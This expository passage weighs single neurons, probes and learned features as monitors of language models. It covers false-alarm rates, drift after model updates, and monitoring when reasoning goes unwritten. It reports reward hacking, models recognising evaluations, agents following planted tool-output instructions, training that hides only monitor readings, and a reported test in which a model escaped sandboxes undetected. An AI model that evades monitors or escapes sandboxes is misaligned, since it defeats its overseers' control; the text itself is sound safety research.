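To find out what a model attends to, it is more important to know which inputs activate a unit than which tokens it promotes. A reliable detector of sentence boundaries would be useful even if it promoted no particular word. But naming units by their inputs is difficult here too. Oskin looked at the tokens that most activated the crisp and contextual attention channels, and only about half of the channels had a clear theme. One responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

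Simple properties of the text often had a unit of their own. In layer 10 of the model with the learned gate, the best single unit had an AUROC of 1.00 for line breaks and 0.97 for digits. A more abstract pattern, active at clause and sentence boundaries and on words such as "But", "If" and "When", involved 21 units, and no single unit could stand in for the group, so giving every unit a logical form does not stop a model from spreading a concept across many of them. Removing any one "A and B" unit from the model typically barely changed its predictions, but removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65, which nearly doubled the perplexity.

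## Deciding whether to rely on a unit in use

Even if a unit has a sensible name and known error rates, anyone about to act on its reading should check whether something else would do the job better. This applies whether somebody found the unit in a finished model or trained the model to have it. The three main alternatives are a linear probe on the whole layer, a learned feature, and a check of the text without looking inside the model.

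### Probes, features and text

A linear probe on a layer's units can put all its weight on one unit, so with enough labelled examples it should do at least as well as the best single unit. A single unit has a better chance of beating the probe when labels are scarce or wrong, because it offers fewer ways to overfit the training data.

By the same reasoning, learned features should help in difficult conditions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using the 113 tasks on which Shabalin and Piotrowski later compared neurons with transcoder features. They trained ordinary classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they then selected the method that did best on validation data and applied it to new data, as a practitioner might. With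 plenty of training data, they selected autoencoder features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than when those features were unavailable.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful gain from the features when they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer than the other. When the training data had wrong labels or the test data was of a different kind, logistic regression (a standard linear probe) did better on average. The features beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of tasks. That rose to 19.6 percent on a subset of tasks when the feature classifiers could use every token instead of only the last, but fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could do the same. The researchers accept that more tuning might help the features, and they regard their tests as only one piece of evidence about autoencoders.

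One case does favour a single unit, a feature that is active on ungrammatical sentences. Its AUROC on a standard grammar test was only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test's labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences the feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But over all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have been worse where the labels were right. Logistic regression also found many of the mislabelled sentences, so the feature wasn't needed to discover the problem.

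A check of the text is harder to outperform than it may seem, because a model computes its activations from the text it has read, so they contain no information that the text lacks. Xueping Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states formally that an ideal reader of everything the model has read can do at least as well as any reader of its activations. Real readers are not ideal, however, and working out what a model will do with a text may require running the model. The practical reason to read activations is that the model has already done that computation.

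### Watching for cyberattacks in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with language models that read and judged the same prompts. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

| Method | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts | Weighted error |
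|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Linear probe averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. By this measure, the better probes came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain 8 percent to Flash seemed to give a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars are wide.

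The last row of the table also applies to reading a neuron, which has a separate value at every token that the reader must combine into one reading. The linear probe averages its values across tokens. Some of the test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them harmless code, and a short request hardly changes an average over so many. Taking the highest value avoids this problem but gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. One probe that took the highest values missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts.

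Other companies are working on similar monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at a task, and proposes using them for real-time monitoring. Like Google's monitors, these are probes rather than single neurons. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so outside tests would be welcome.

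### Ninety hits and 9,999 false alarms

The butterfly unit in AlexNet had low precision because Monarchs were rare, and the things people most want to detect in conversations are often rarer. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is relevant, which makes 100. A unit with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent gives

hits: 0.90 × 100 = 90,

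false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 336 hours a day, the full working day of 42 people. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, there could be only 90 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 90/999,900, or about 0.009 percent.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
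|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |

On short prompts, Google's automatically discovered probe roughly matches the middle row, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and recall of about 90 percent. At this base rate, about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false even with a very good probe.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a language model reads the 10,089 conversations that the first unit flags, and also has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, 81 hits and about 100 false alarms remain. The language model has to read only 1 percent of the traffic. But this calculation assumes that the unit and the language model make unrelated mistakes. A harmless question about computer security may well confuse both, so the language model's error rates have to be measured on conversations that the unit has flagged.

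The false-positive rate must also be measured per item that people will review, such as a conversation. Gao points out that if each attempt at a task has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. A neuron has many more chances to raise one. If any token in a 1,000-token conversation can set off the alarm, a per-token rate of one in 11 million guarantees a rate of at most 0.009 percent per conversation. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar readings, so a somewhat higher per-token rate would meet the same limit, but reviewers still can't use a per-token rate to predict the number of alarms.

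Establishing such a low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose the threshold is the highest reading among *m* independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false-positive rate is above α is at most (1 − α)^*m*. Keeping that chance below 5 percent requires 59 harmless cases for a rate of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and about 33,000 for 0.009 percent. A threshold set this way may still have poor recall, because the highest of 33,000 harmless readings may be above nearly all the relevant ones.

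A monitor with a high AUROC may still be a poor alarm at the threshold chosen for it. Gao tested monitors that had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out planted instructions it had read in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10 percent, gave false alarms in 19 and 20 percent of cases. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases in advance and so treats the test as too small to settle the matter.

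### When a working unit stops working

Units most often fail on new kinds of input. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a feature for the phrase "living room" whose AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after translation into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Classifiers built on hallucination neurons also often failed on questions of a different kind. Such failures may go unnoticed, because a unit that misses French conversations raises fewer alarms.

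Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations won't reveal this. In the example above, only ten of the roughly 990,000 unflagged conversations each day are relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of containing even one. If recall fell by half, that chance would rise to only about 5 or 6 percent. It is more practical to keep a set of known relevant cases, add examples in new languages and formats, and run them through the system regularly.

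Such test cases also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A unit's readings on obvious tests may therefore differ from its readings in ordinary use.

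An indicator can fail after a model update even if users and their questions stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold for 1 percent false alarms, and then replaced the underlying model with a newer version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

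A shift in the scores can cause this. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the update raises every score, harmless or harmful, by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless average, so 15 percent of harmless prompts exceed it. Updates can also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim registered predictions in advance for a further 63 comparisons. The changes in average and spread together predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90 percent of cases, while the change in average alone did so in 73 percent.

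The one large fall, which is more worrying for a safety alarm, came when Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The share of harmful prompts the probe flagged fell from 74 to 37 percent, while AUROC fell by only 0.004. Someone watching the number of alarms might have taken the drop as good news.

Most of the rises came from a group of tests that mainly followed a base model through instruction training. Those tests also differed from the rest in how the model received its prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the rises. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) separates the kinds of update more directly. It reports that most probes still work when a model's weights are stored less precisely to save memory, but that fine-tuning often makes probes unreliable. It recommends re-testing after any fine-tuning. However, its criteria for an unreliable probe rely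 on AUROC and would have flagged none of Shire and Kim's 18 cases.

The repairs also differ. That study recommends translating the new model's activations back into the old model's terms. Shire and Kim tried this with one standard kind of linear map, and the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of their first group. This takes little effort and needs no new labels, but checking recall still requires labelled harmful prompts.

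These experiments used probes, but the same problem should arise with a single neuron, because it also needs a threshold. Fine-tuning may also change what the neuron responds to, and choosing a new threshold can't fix that. A learned feature has a further problem because its autoencoder was fitted to the old model's activations.

The last cause of failure is training that rewards low readings. If developers penalise a model whenever a unit is active, training may reduce the unwanted behaviour, or it may reduce only the reading. Repeatedly choosing between versions of a model by their readings has a similar but weaker effect. Alarms become rarer whether the behaviour or only the reading has fallen, so developers need human review, or a second monitor that had no part in training, to tell which has happened. If these checks keep finding the behaviour at the old rate while the unit is active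 less often, the unit has stopped being an indicator. It is sensible to keep at least one good monitor out of training for this check.

### How much evidence for which use

The evidence a unit needs depends on what happens if it is wrong.

| Use of the unit | What to establish first | What to re-test, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | A plausible name, from strong examples in more than one dataset | Detection, on new data, before reporting the idea as a finding |
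| Debugging | Detection on the kind of input that goes wrong; use, by changing the unit | Both, after the fix |
| One alarm among several | Detection at a fixed threshold on realistic traffic; hits that the other alarms miss | False-positive rate and recall at every model update, and when languages, users or input lengths change |
| Sole safeguard | Detection with almost no misses, use and localisation; control as well if the response is to change the unit | All of these before every release, with known cases running continuously in between |

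A false hypothesis wastes some of a researcher's time, but a unit with many false positives can still suggest a good idea. So the grammar feature was worth examining, even with an AUROC of 0.76.

Debugging requires more evidence, because the developer intends to change something. Suppose a scene classifier labels snowy car parks as ski resorts, and a snow unit is highly active on them. The unit is a reasonable lead, but the developer should set it to zero on those photographs and compare the effect with that of removing random units of similar activity. If the mistakes persist, other snow units may be responsible, or the classifier may be relying on the hills behind the cars. If the mistakes disappear, it is probably better to add photographs of snowy car parks to the training data than to remove the unit permanently, because the model needs it to recognise real ski resorts. Retraining changes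 the model, so both tests have to be run again afterwards.

A unit can serve as an alarm even if the model doesn't use it, but evidence that the model does use it is a reason to expect the alarm to keep working after later training.

The value of an extra alarm depends on how many cases it catches that the existing monitors miss, and on how many false alarms it adds. Suppose the existing monitors catch 80 of 100 relevant cases and a new unit catches 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, the unit will catch about ten of the 20 cases the monitors miss. But it could also catch none of those 20, or all of them, with the same overall recall, so it has to be tested on the cases the monitors miss. Gao similarly requires a probe to improve on what the visible text allows, and then to work at a fixed threshold on new data. None of the four settings in that study met the full standard for an alarm.

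### Beside visible reasoning

Most existing monitors for the most capable language models are other language models that read a system's actions and written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning works better than looking at actions alone. Both sources of evidence are getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps. 凤凰网 reports that the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

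The institute also tested a monitor that had access only to the models' actions. For this test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards. Attempts that needed the most complicated actions almost always set off the alarm.

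Readings from inside the model could make up for some of this loss, since a model that writes nothing down still has activations. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is investigating them. But AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, and the evidence on probes supports this. Google's probes detect one well-defined kind of request, for which experts could label examples. Written reasoning can reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a unit can only indicate the concept that somebody tested it for.

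A single unit is a poor sole safeguard, because the operator has to assume that the thing it detects is absent whenever the unit is inactive. That is a localisation claim, and it did not hold for most hallucination neurons because other neurons carried the same signal. Even the whole-layer probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. With 100 such attacks a day, about nine would get through, and the operator would have no second monitor to reveal them. Adding a different kind of check, or restricting what the system can do, would reduce the risk more than gathering further evidence for the unit.
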